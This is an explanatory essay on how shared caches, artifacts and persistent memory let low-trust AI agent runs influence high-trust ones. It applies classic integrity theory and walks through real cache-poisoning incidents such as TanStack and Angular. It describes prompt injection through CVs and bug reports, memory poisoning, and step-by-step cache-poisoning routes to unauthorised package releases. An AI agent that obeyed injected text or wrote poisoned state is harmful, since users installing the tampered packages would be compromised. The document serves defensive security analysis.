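# Shared state as a path from low-trust to high-trust AI agent runs

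## What agent runs share and why their trust levels differ

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or post messages. An agent run, which many products call a session, is one execution of an agent on one task. Each run has its own inputs, tools and permissions. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a typical run. The service prepares a container (an isolated software environment) with a copy of the project's code and sets the agent's internet access, which is off by default. Setup scripts may use passwords and access keys, but the service removes them before the agent starts. The agent then runs commands in a loop, writing code and testing it. When it finishes, it presents an answer and a list of its changes, and the user decides whether to propose those changes to the project.

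Agents read a great deal of material written by strangers, such as bug reports, emails and web pages, so developers often give the agents that read it no secrets and no right to change anything important. Such an agent may still be able to write to shared state, which is anything that one run can write and a later run can read, such as a cache, file, record or memory. If a run with more permissions later reads what the agent wrote, an outsider can influence that run, even though its owners never meant it to take input from outsiders.

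### Inputs and permissions

How far to trust a run depends on who can influence its inputs, and how much damage it can do depends on its permissions. Outsiders can influence the inputs of a low-trust run, so its owners usually give it few permissions. A high-trust run holds valuable permissions, such as the right to publish software. A run can also have both valuable permissions and inputs that outsiders can influence, as when an email assistant reads every incoming message and can send mail from its owner's account.

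Inputs matter so much because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may follow the instruction. This can happen because the language model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text, with no built-in line between them, and predicts what comes next. SQL injection, the older database attack that prompt injection is named after, has a reliable remedy because programmers can keep commands and data apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find an equally complete fix for prompt injection.

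Developers who cannot rule out an injection can still limit what the agent can do afterwards. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent that works without human supervision to at most two of three properties per session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The count restarts when a new session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model has in front of it).

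### Agents in software projects

Software projects now use many agents and also run the jobs that publish software, so the same project often has both low-trust and high-trust runs.

A project keeps its code in a repository. On a hosting platform such as GitHub, anyone can read a public repository, but only people with write access can change it. Everyone else works through a fork, which GitHub's *Contributing to projects* describes as a new repository that shares its code with the original. Outsiders make changes in the fork and then open a pull request to propose them to the project. They can also open an issue, GitHub's term for a public bug report or request, and comment on other people's issues.

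Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds, tests and releases software when a repository changes. In GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, a project defines each automatic process in a file called a workflow. The workflow lists the jobs to run and the event that starts them, such as a code change, a time of day, a pull request or a new issue. Each workflow run on GitHub's own machines gets a fresh virtual machine. A workflow that publishes new versions needs a release credential, a secret key or token that a public package registry accepts as proof that an upload comes from the project. Anyone who controls a run that holds this credential can send software to everyone who installs the package.

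*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI, points out that an agent run as a step in a workflow inherits the workflow's permissions. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 such workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their worked example, adapted from the repository of OpenAI's Codex, is an agent that labels new issues and receives each issue's title and text directly in its prompt. They also examined 1,033 ready-made workflow components from GitHub's AI category and related searches. Of these, 732 called a language model, and only 21 offered explicit control over who may trigger them.

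Some workflows that outsiders can start have broad permissions. GitHub (2026) describes a commonly misused pull-request trigger that gives a workflow the project's own access token, secrets and main cache.

### The four kinds of shared state

Each run starts with a fresh machine and a fresh context window. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state that a session can influence a later one only if it leaves behind something that outlasts it. Stored content has no effect until it enters a later run, either because the system loads it by default or because the run searches for it, opens a file or calls a tool.

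A build cache, the plainest case, holds files, usually the outside packages a project depends on, so that later workflow runs can restore them and save time. According to GitHub's *cache action usage*, a run requests an entry by name, and if no entry has exactly that name, the service saves a new one when the job succeeds. A run can restore entries from its own branch (a parallel version of the code) and from the default branch, usually called main, so anything saved on the default branch is available across the repository. When an ordinary pull request starts a run, however, only re-runs of the same pull request can restore what that run saves. GitHub deletes entries that no run has accessed for more than seven days, so an entry used nightly can last far longer than a week. The service neither signs nor verifies the contents, so a run that restores an entry gets no dependable record of the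 files' provenance, meaning where they came from and who influenced them.

An artifact is a file that one workflow run saves for another run or a person to use, such as a finished program or a test log. GitHub's *Caching dependencies to speed up workflows* distinguishes artifacts, which store what a particular job produced, from caches, which store files that seldom change and that many runs reuse. According to GitHub's *Storing workflow data as artifacts*, everything that a workflow run calls can write to that run's artifacts, and other jobs in the workflow can read them. GitHub keeps artifacts for 90 days unless an organisation changes the setting.

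Persistent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and receives again in later ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and loads them at the start of every conversation. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, ChatGPT brings saved memories into the same user's later chats and keeps them until the user deletes them. OpenAI warns that a memory can remain even after the user deletes the chat it came from.

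Other memories are shared more widely. Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant, stores facts about a repository and can provide them to any user who has the feature there. The agent that reviews pull requests can use facts that the coding agent recorded. GitHub deletes a fact after 28 days without use, and Copilot checks each fact against the current code before relying on it. Copilot creates these facts only in response to actions by people with write access, but an agent started by a maintainer may well read an outsider's text during its run.

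The rest of what runs leave for one another in ordinary work is in shared workspaces and records, such as files in a repository, comments and labels on issues, and rows in a database. Anyone with access to the workspace may be a writer or a reader, and the content generally stays until somebody changes or removes it. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each cloud session of Claude Code gets a fresh virtual machine but starts from a copy of the repository, with every file that people or agents have saved there, including instructions addressed to the agent. Some workspaces last only hours. OpenAI keeps a prepared Codex container for up to 12 hours and, for business customers, shares it among all users of the same environment. The company describes the saved container as the result of the setup script, before any agent has worked in it.

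### A labelling agent and a nightly release

Suppose a project has an agent that reads public bug reports and labels them. A workflow starts the agent whenever someone opens a report. Since anyone can write one, the maintainers have given the agent no secrets and no write access to the code. A separate release workflow builds and publishes the software every night. It holds the release credential and reads nothing that the public writes. Both workflows need the same outside packages, so the maintainers let them share a build cache to save a few minutes.

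A reviewer who checked each workflow separately would pass both, because each has two of the three properties and Meta's rule allows two. The labelling run processes untrustworthy input and can change labels, but it has no access to anything sensitive. The release job has sensitive access and can publish, but it appears to take no untrustworthy input.

The cache still connects them. An outsider who misdirects the labelling agent might get harmful content into the cache. The release job would then restore that content as if it were ordinary packages, with access to the release credential. Placing harmful content in a cache that another run will restore is called cache poisoning. The equivalent for agents with memory is memory poisoning, in which someone causes an agent to store harmful content that affects its later sessions. Keeping secrets out of the labelling run doesn't prevent cache poisoning,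 because the attack relies on the run's permission to write to the cache, which the maintainers granted for speed.

If outsiders can influence the cache, the release job processes untrustworthy input and has all three properties, so it is fair to say the reviewer applied the rule carelessly. In its example of an internal coding agent, Meta itself recommends filtering everything the agent reads by author. But the reviewer can only see that the cache is untrustworthy by knowing who else writes to it, and the release job's definition does not include that information. Someone has to trace the stored content from its writers to its readers. Xie and colleagues likewise argue that agent security in general should move from examining single interactions to following information through storage.

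GitHub documented this gap in the guide to its code-scanning tool, CodeQL, where the example of a workflow open to cache poisoning contains a job with no permissions. GitHub has since closed the particular route used in the invented example. Until June 2026, a workflow could write to the cache regardless of which event triggered it. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can start, and that run in the context of the default branch, can only read the shared cache there. That restriction would now apply to the labelling run. Wang and colleagues describe an attack before the change that compromised the coding agent Cline by much the same path, from the text of an issue through a poisoned cache to an unauthorised package release.

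### Integrity, leaks and the word "covert"

In the example, the release job loses the integrity of its data. Data has integrity when everyone who shaped it is at least as trusted as the reader assumes, and computer security has had formal rules for this property for decades. Integrity can fail without an attacker. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on securing agent memory, notes that shared state can accidentally contaminate other users' work, and that storage turns a brief exposure into a lasting influence.

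Leaks go in the opposite direction, from high-trust runs to low-trust ones. If a high-trust run saves a password in a cache, a low-trust run may read it. GitHub advises against storing credentials in caches because anyone who can open a pull request can read the base branch's caches. A defence against one harm may not prevent the other. For example, making the cache read-only for the labelling agent protects the release job from bad content, but the agent could still read a password stored there.

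A path such as the one from the labelling agent to the release job is a covert channel, meaning that it carries influence or information although nobody designed it for communication. "Covert" refers to the lack of intention, and the storage itself is usually visible. GitHub documents how its caches work and who can read them. Repository owners can review and delete the facts in Copilot Memory, and developers can list, sort and delete a repository's cache entries in GitHub's web interface. GitHub mentions sorting by size, creation time and last access, but a maintainer could not tell from these that a stranger's bug report had influenced the contents.

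## What integrity theory requires of shared state

Most of the theory behind shared state dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when many users' programs ran on one large computer. Researchers wanted to stop one program from leaking another's secrets or corrupting its data, and their results cover anything that one program can write and another can read. The results therefore apply to agent runs with a cache or a memory, although the theory fits language models less well than it fits ordinary programs.

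### Confinement and storage channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. Confinement means constraining the service so that it can't leak the data to the service's owner, whatever its code does. Lampson starts from the rule that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect the data and hand it over when its owner next called. A confined program may call other programs only if they are also confined or the customer trusts them.

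A memoryless program can still leak through storage outside itself, such as a file that its owner reads later. Lampson distinguishes these storage channels from legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service, and from covert channels, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He would have counted a shared build cache as storage, because he reserved "covert" for paths not intended to carry information at all. He thought storage channels were fairly straightforward to block, and that the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage. That difficulty remains, because a CI service can make each run memoryless by starting it on a fresh machine, yet still carry data from one run to the next through a shared cache.

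In his note, Lampson justifies his conditions informally rather than proving them, and he doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The note also addresses secrecy rather than integrity. If the service returns wrong results, he sees no general technical remedy except certifying the program.

### Labels that travel with data

Dorothy Denning formalized information flow in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, every file or variable has a security class, and a flow relation specifies whether information may flow from one class to another. When a program computes a value from objects of classes A and B, the value belongs to the combined class A ⊕ B. Denning shows that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice. In a lattice, any two classes have a single lowest class that both may flow into, and A ⊕ B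 is that class for A and B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

Permission to flow is transitive, so if information may go from A to B and from B to C, it may go from A to C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure whenever each operation is secure by itself. With shared state, this means a reviewer can check each run's reads and writes against the labels instead of tracing every chain of runs, provided that every stored item has a correct label. In the example of the labelling agent, nothing in the release job's definition revealed who else wrote to the cache, but a label on the cache would have.

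Labels can go missing between runs, however. Denning gives an example in which two processes run one after the other and share a variable, c. The first sets c to false, then changes it to true only if a secret value, a, is false. The second sets b to false, then changes it to true only if c is false. As a result, b ends up equal to a but still has the label for public data. The mechanism raises a label only when a write happens, and whichever value a has, one of the two conditional writes doesn't happen. The system also discards the first process's class before the second one starts. Denning's remedy is to update the labels of everything a process's decisions could have affected when that process ends, including anything it didn't write to.

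### Biba's rules

Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, deals with improper modification rather than leaks. It gives an integrity level to every subject (an active program) and every object (stored data). A subject's level depends on how trustworthy its user is, and an object's level on how much damage sabotaging it could do. Biba distinguishes direct sabotage, in which a program overwrites something it shouldn't, from indirect sabotage, in which a program uses data or code that a malicious program has already corrupted. He compares indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food. Cache poisoning is a clear example of indirect sabotage.

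In Biba's strict policy, levels are fixed and two rules govern storage:

- A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own.
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own.

A further rule prevents a subject from starting another subject at a higher integrity level. Biba then proves that information can't move to a higher level. Suppose it passes from object o₁ through subject s₁ to object o₂, and so on to object oₙ. Every subject is at or below the level of what it read, and every object is at or below the level of the subject that wrote it. If L is the integrity level, then L(oₙ) ≤ L(sₙ₋₁) ≤ L(oₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ L(o₁). A low-integrity source therefore can't influence a higher-integrity object, however many runs lie between them.

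The low-water-mark policy lets a subject read anything but lowers its level afterwards:

new level of reader = min(level of reader, level of object read)

The write rule still applies, using the lowered level. Biba proves the same result for this policy.

### Three runs and one cache

This example uses the project with the labelling agent and the nightly release, and adds a test run that checks changes from people with write access. Something is at level 1 if anyone may have influenced it, level 2 if only people with write access have, and level 3 if only the release maintainers have. Bug reports are at level 1, and the project's entry in the package registry is at level 3. The low-water-mark policy changes the levels as follows.

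| Event | Labelling run | Test run | Release run | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Labelling run reads a bug report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Labelling run tries to save to the cache: refused | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Test run restores the cache and saves to it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Release run restores the cache | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Release run tries to publish: refused | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

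The policy stops the attack when the labelling run tries to save. It also stops the nightly release, because the release run has read a cache that ordinary contributors can influence. Restarting the release wouldn't help, because the new run would restore the same cache and fall to level 2 again. The maintainers could raise the cache to level 3, but then the test run couldn't save to it. It would probably be better to give the release run its own cache.

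Under the strict policy, the system would not let the release run restore the cache. The run would stay at level 3 and could publish after downloading its packages from a source at that level. Biba recommended the strict policy partly because a refused read leaves the subject's level unchanged, whereas a subject whose level has fallen can't recover without starting afresh. The drawback is that many objects become unreadable.

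### Drift, and the step that raises a level

Biba also describes a version of the low-water mark in which every write succeeds, and the object falls to the writer's level if that is lower. With the same three runs, the labelling run's save takes the cache from 2 to min(2, 1) = 1. The test run restores the cache and falls to 1. The release run falls to min(3, 1) = 1, and when it publishes, the registry entry also falls to 1. A single bug report has brought everything to the lowest level. The rules made the contamination visible but blocked nothing. Biba thought this version poorly suited to real computer systems, though he saw some use for an unenforced form as an audit tool.

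Integrity levels drift downwards because neither version has a rule that raises them. But projects need some low-integrity information to have high-integrity effects. A stranger's bug report should sometimes lead to a fix in the next release, which requires someone to check the information and raise its level. A maintainer does this when they review a proposed change and merge it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls raising a level "endorsement". In its design, a separate model with no tools reads the untrusted text and may answer only in a fixed format, which leaves an attacker much less room to influence the agent.

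The step that raises data's integrity level is a natural target for attackers. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties to agree to it, an idea the paper traces to the separation of duties in Clark and Wilson's integrity model. It also requires that someone who controls only low-integrity data be unable to trigger the step. Biba's proof doesn't cover this step because it applies only to reads and writes that obey his rules.

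Biba's looser alternative, the ring policy, keeps the write rule but lets subjects read anything without losing their level, so each reader must check what it reads. If the shared cache is at level 1, a release job that restores it unchecked is in effect following the ring policy without the checks the policy requires.

### Whose permission a program uses

Integrity levels don't determine whose authority a program is using. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority both from its user and from its own permission to write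 in the directory, but it couldn't specify which one a particular write relied on.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file would not have had a capability for it. Hardy argues from this incident and his experience building a capability-based system, but offers no proof.

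The labelling agent closely resembles the compiler. It has the maintainers' permission to write to the cache, and a stranger's text can direct how it uses that permission. The rule David C relays, that a model's privileges should be lowered to match its input, rests on the same idea. The release job's problem is closer to the Trojan horse, which Hardy mentions as the companion problem, in which someone runs a harmful program and thereby gives it their own authority. Keeping the release credential away from the step that runs restored packages would limit the damage, but poisoned packages could still end up in the software the job publishes.

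### The isolation rule in SLSA

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, puts part of this theory into a standard. In the current version, 1.2, Build Level 1 requires provenance for each package, and Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign that provenance. Build Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that none can "inject false entries into a build cache used by another build". A build's output must be identical whether or not it uses the cache. The isolation requirement also applies between builds of the same project, as with the labelling run and the release job.

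Unlike Biba's policies, this rule doesn't require anyone to assign each workflow an integrity level, because the cache may affect a build's speed but not its output. The guarantee covers well-intentioned builds, so a project can still choose to request risky inputs. Signed provenance also doesn't imply isolation. SLSA (2026) explains that malicious releases of the TanStack packages carried valid provenance from a platform that did not meet Level 3.

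The test of identical output can't apply to an agent's persistent memory, because that memory is meant to change how later sessions turn out. Memory has to rely on labels instead, so someone has to work out which label a model's output should get.

### One context, many sources

An engineer can often establish which inputs to an ordinary program affected which outputs. A language model mixes all its sources in one text, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating their influence inside the model as an unsolved research problem. Older tools for tracking untrusted data follow values through memory locations and registers. But *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may summarise or translate an attacker's text, or use it to choose its next action, so there may be no copied value to follow.

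It is safest to assume that any output may depend on any input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes this the default by combining the labels of everything the model received into the output's label, which deliberately overstates the dependence. For integrity, this amounts to Biba's low-water mark. If an agent reads twenty files at level 3 and one comment at level 1, everything it writes afterwards is at level 1, even an accurate summary of the twenty files. Biba's theorem therefore still holds for language models, but only in a coarse form, and levels can fall to the lowest level within a single run. Some designs, including that of Costa and colleagues, slow this fall by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context.

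More precise tracking gives a weaker guarantee. Costa and colleagues formally characterise what their kind of label tracking can enforce, and consider it enough to stop most practical prompt injections. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agent programs, objects that their confidentiality guarantee ignores cases where data determines which action the program takes next. Denning's two processes leaked a secret this way, and agents constantly choose actions based on what they read. The guarantee also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

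Denning's other problem, the loss of labels between processes, has also returned. *MemLineage* (2026) reports that the design by Costa and colleagues erases its labels at the end of each execution. The design can control what an agent does within a run, but a later run that reads the agent's notes will have no record that a stranger influenced them unless the notes are stored with a lasting label.

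### What the proofs assume

A proof in this tradition shows that no sequence of permitted operations can carry low-integrity information into a high-integrity object. It doesn't assume that the programs behave well, which makes it attractive for agents, since nobody can guarantee that a model will resist injection. It does assume that the labels are right. Biba writes that his strict policy prevents sabotage only to the extent that people assign levels properly. If the maintainers give the shared cache level 3 because it seems harmless, a poisoned package can reach the release even if every later step obeys the rules. The proof also relies on a reference monitor, which must check every access, work correctly and be safe from tampering. In agent systems, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* extends the same requirement to the labels and to the software that passes them on.

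The proofs' assumptions about storage are easier to overlook. A proof covers only the kinds of storage in its model, and Denning explicitly leaves out covert channels such as system load. Stored items must also keep their labels. *PerMIT*, which gives machine-checked integrity theorems for agent memory, assumes that nobody can alter a block of memory once it is written. Untrusted text can become trusted there only if the system displays it exactly and a person or another model accepts it. The theorems don't establish that the decision to accept it will be a good one.

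*ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agent memory and raises a problem that earlier labelled operating systems did not face, because agents save checkpoints and later return to them. If someone withdraws trust from a memory after a checkpoint was saved, restoring that checkpoint could bring the memory back with its former label. The monitor would then apply every rule correctly, but to an outdated label.

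## Build caches poisoned through outside code contributions

The best-documented cases of cache poisoning involve ordinary CI jobs, not AI agents. In each case, a low-trust run executed something an outsider had put into a pull request, and a high-trust run later restored what the first run had saved in the cache. These cases matter for agents because GitHub's cache did not distinguish between kinds of writers. *Help Us Improve GitHub Actions Cache Isolation*, GitHub's request for developers' comments on a redesign, lists AI agent workflows among those that could write to the same shared cache as everything else.

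### Branches as the boundary

Until June 2026, GitHub Actions divided the cache by branch, without regard to privilege. A run on any branch could restore the main branch's entries, but according to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, a run on main could not restore entries from branches created from it. This suited a feature meant to save time, because a new branch usually needs packages that main has already downloaded, while main does not need the files saved by experimental branches. The rule also kept most outsiders from adding to main's cache, because entries saved by ordinary pull requests were stored outside it.

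Outsiders could still trigger some workflows that ran in the context of the default branch and so shared its cache with the release workflow. One event that allowed this was `pull_request_target`, the commonly misused trigger mentioned earlier. Projects use it to label or comment on pull requests from forks, which requires the project's own access token. It becomes dangerous when the workflow also fetches and runs the fork's code. GitHub calls this mistake a "pwn request" and blames it for several supply-chain incidents, in which attackers reach a program's users by tampering with how the program is built or distributed.

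Many maintainers who ran outsiders' code this way withheld secrets from the workflow and gave it an access token that could only read the repository. This precaution failed because caching didn't use that token. GitHub gave every run a separate internal credential for the cache and, as GitHub explains, issued it independently of the permissions declared in the workflow file. A run could therefore write to the cache even if the file gave it only read permissions.

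Biba's rules require each stored item to have a label that reflects how far to trust whoever influenced it. GitHub's branch label recorded only where a run took place, so a stranger's code and a maintainer's approved change got the same label if both ran in the context of the main branch.

### Khan's research in 2024

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem while building a tool to detect pwn requests (*The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, 2024). The tool kept flagging workflows that ran outsiders' code with a read-only token and no secrets. Khan first took these for false alarms, then realised that such a workflow could write to the cache that more privileged workflows restored.

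Khan also found that the service enforced only the branch boundary. The run that saved an entry chose its name, so it could use a name that another workflow would later request. The run that restored the entry unpacked everything in it without checking that the files belonged in the folders the workflow had asked to cache, so a poisoned entry could replace other project files. Nobody could change an existing entry, which gave some protection, but Khan found a way to bypass this restriction.

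Khan's main test case was Angular, Google's web framework. One of its workflows used an outside service to test pull requests from forks, without requiring a maintainer's approval. Before Khan's finding, the worst likely outcome was the theft of that service's access token, and he supposes Google had accepted that risk. Google couldn't reproduce the cache attack in a fork and gave Khan permission to try it on the real repository. On 9 March 2024 a scheduled workflow restored his planted entry and ran his code. The entry also broke Angular's builds because it contained an outdated copy of a project file, and Khan told Google which entries to delete. Google set the reward at $1,000 because the credentials his code could reach controlled only Angular's documentation websites.

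Khan named other projects with the same weakness. He had demonstrated the attack with Angular, but for these projects he only described what an attacker could have done.

| Project | What an attacker could have reached | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| MDN, Mozilla's web documentation | The content of the public site | $3,000 |
| Hyperledger Besu, software for the Ethereum network | The credential for publishing its container images | $2,000 |
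| Temporian, a Google project | A workflow with write access to the repository | None listed |
| Chainguard's Terraform provider for Cosign | A release workflow with access to a signing key | None listed |

In a separate report, Khan told GitHub that the cache credential worked for six hours, even after the run that received it had ended. GitHub confirmed this but replied that it posed no significant security risk, since an attacker who had the credential could misuse it anyway. That is a reasonable answer about the six hours, but it doesn't address why a run with no other privileges should have had the credential at all. Khan replied that the extra hours meant an attacker needed fewer attempts, so a maintainer was less likely to notice. GitHub later stopped the credential from writing to the cache after a job ended, though a run could still poison the cache while it was in progress. Khan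 dates this change to around November or December 2024 in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026).

### Ultralytics

In December 2024, seven months after Khan's post, attackers used a build cache to compromise Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The attackers got in through a previously reported weakness in the project's workflows. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the first malicious version to the evening of 4 December. That version stayed available for about twelve hours, and a second, released the next day, for about one hour. ReversingLabs found that the first version downloaded a program to mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

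The Python Package Index (PyPI), the registry that distributed the library, gave its own account in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Public signing logs showed that the first malicious releases had come from the project's usual workflow, so the harmful code must have been in the source repository or been added during the build. Investigators later found that the attack had targeted the build cache.

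On 7 December, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions directly, using an old PyPI access token that the project had never revoked and that its workflow could still read. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project adopted a newer way of publishing. Only the first two of the four malicious releases are therefore evidence for the cache route. The later two show why clearing a poisoned cache may not end an attack, because any lasting credential that a compromised run could read still works until someone revokes it.

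PyPI's advice to publishers afterwards was to avoid both `pull_request_target` and shared caches when building and releasing software.

### Angular's development infrastructure

Khan returned to Angular in December 2025 after his scanning tool flagged a new workflow in a separate repository, where the Angular team keeps its development tools. The workflow was a test that only printed information about the repository. It had a read-only token and no secrets, but an outsider could make it run commands by opening a pull request.

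A scheduled job in the same repository restored packages from the cache and held an access token for angular-robot, the account that proposes updates to Angular's dependencies. Khan poisoned the cache entries this job would use and received the token when the job ran the next day. He labels these steps as demonstrated.

The stolen token could change labels in the main Angular repository but not its code. When angular-robot changed one of its own pull requests, though, the team's automation left existing approvals in place. Khan argued, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker could have altered one of these pull requests after maintainers approved it, and that merging it could have exposed a key with administrative control of the repository. Google accepted the argument, classified the report as a supply-chain compromise of a flagship project, and paid $31,337.

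Google pays the most for that category, so Khan had a reason to argue for the worst outcome. But he did use a run with no secrets to obtain one from a high-trust run, and that result doesn't depend on the steps he argued for. The team disabled the workflow within two days of adding it, and Google has since fixed the weakness.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Developers install them from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The project used trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from one workflow designated in advance. The workflow obtains a short-lived token when it runs instead of storing a permanent password.

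Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise* (2026), first published on the day of the attack, gives the following timeline. The times are in UTC and many are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | An outsider opens a pull request from a fork. Two workflows that use `pull_request_target` start automatically. |
| 11:29 | One of them saves a poisoned entry of 1.1 GB in the main branch's cache. |
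| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request and closes it. |
| 19:15–19:16 | A maintainer merges two unrelated pull requests, and each merge starts the release workflow. |
| 19:20 | The first set of malicious versions reaches npm. |
| 19:26 | The second set reaches npm, for a total of 84 versions of 42 packages. |
| 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack publicly. |
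| 20:00 | A maintainer acknowledges the report. |
| 21:00 | A scan of all 295 TanStack packages confirms which ones the attacker changed, and the team starts marking the bad versions as deprecated. |
| 21:30 | The team traces the attack to the cache and deletes every entry in its repositories. |

The workflow that saved the cache entry measured how each pull request would change the size of the libraries, so it had to build the outsider's code. Its author had seen the risk and split the work into two jobs, one to build the code and another to post the result as a comment. According to a note in the file, the build job was meant to stay untrusted, with read-only permissions. Linsley calls the division "correct in spirit". It failed because those permissions did not stop the build job from saving to the cache, which it shared with the release workflow.

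As another safeguard, GitHub held the project's ordinary pull-request workflow for a maintainer's approval, which nobody gave. Workflows using `pull_request_target` were exempt from this requirement.

The poisoned entry had the name that the release workflow would request. When the workflow ran almost eight hours later, it restored the entry as intended. The harmful files ran during the build, took the short-lived publishing token from the job's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. The attacker did not steal a stored npm token or change the release workflow's definition.

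Linsley identifies three weaknesses, each of which he considers necessary to the attack: outside code could write to the project's cache, the release run restored that cache, and any code in the release run could obtain permission to publish. Each was already publicly known. He notes that Khan had documented the cache technique in 2024, and that the attackers copied their method of taking the token from a March 2025 attack. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that developers discussing the attack afterwards said many organisations still didn't know that workflows share caches.

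Anyone who installed an affected version risked having cloud, GitHub and other credentials stolen from that computer. The malware also tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. TanStack had to wait for npm to remove most of the bad versions, because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that others depend on.

TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. The postmortem credits the discovery in one place to a researcher at the security company StepSecurity and in another to someone with the account name carlini. It also says the attack was detected within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the public report about half an hour after the first upload. Linsley thinks the detection was partly luck, because the malware happened to break the tests and this made the attack easy to notice. A more careful attacker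 might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### The postmortem's open questions

Linsley's first version ended with ten questions for the team to answer before closing the postmortem. Several were about the attacker: whether one of the accounts belonged to a real person, what the pull request had first contained, how the malicious code got into the fork and whether other forks contained it. On the cause, the team still had to confirm from the logs that the size-measuring workflow called GitHub's caching component, and to find out whether the attacker had poisoned a second set of entries and whether the attack depended on Nx Cloud, a separate build service. The rest were about the extent of the damage: whether other TanStack repositories had similar workflows, how many people had downloaded the bad versions and whether any maintainer's computer had been affected.

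The official records describe the cache route as fact. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the US government's vulnerability database entry, lists the same three weaknesses as the postmortem. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), which reproduces the security advisory, rates the severity critical (9.6 out of 10). The two descriptions are almost identical, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

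GitHub provided better support when it confirmed in June 2026 that it had been issuing cache credentials with write access for every type of event, including `pull_request_target`. The question about the caching component is therefore less important, because Khan had found that a run received the credential even if its workflow didn't use caching, so the outsider's code could have written to the cache anyway.

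TanStack also published a follow-up. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, the project replaced the `pull_request_target` trigger in its CI with `workflow_run` and disabled its caches. Disabling the caches was probably the more important step, because changing the trigger alone would not have stopped forks' pull requests from poisoning the shared cache. GitHub's June announcement lists `workflow_run`, when started by a fork's pull request, among the triggers that could also allow writes to that cache.

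Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports in its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* that the attack reached its systems on 11 May. The company had said in an earlier update that the intruders downloaded its codebase but did not alter it. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence of tampering in the company's public projects or in the code it delivers to users.

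### Valid provenance on poisoned packages

Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) points out that npm's provenance checks could not distinguish the malicious TanStack packages from legitimate releases. The signatures were genuine and the provenance was accurate because TanStack's release workflow had produced the token that authorised the uploads.

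A simple formula shows what the provenance left out. Suppose a build produces the package

p = f(s, w, k)

where s is the source code, w is the workflow and k is whatever the run restored from the cache. Provenance ties p to s and w, so a user can confirm that this workflow built this package from this version of the code. The user learns nothing about k, and an attacker who controls k can change p while s and w stay the same.

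Khan had demonstrated this in 2024 with a small program of his own, written to print a greeting. After he poisoned the cache, the release workflow built a version that printed something else but had valid provenance linking it to the unchanged source. Khan also quotes GitHub's warning, in its announcement of its signing feature that May, that provenance alone doesn't make a build process secure. Meeting the SLSA requirement that a cache must never change a build's output would remove the problem, because k would then have no effect on p.

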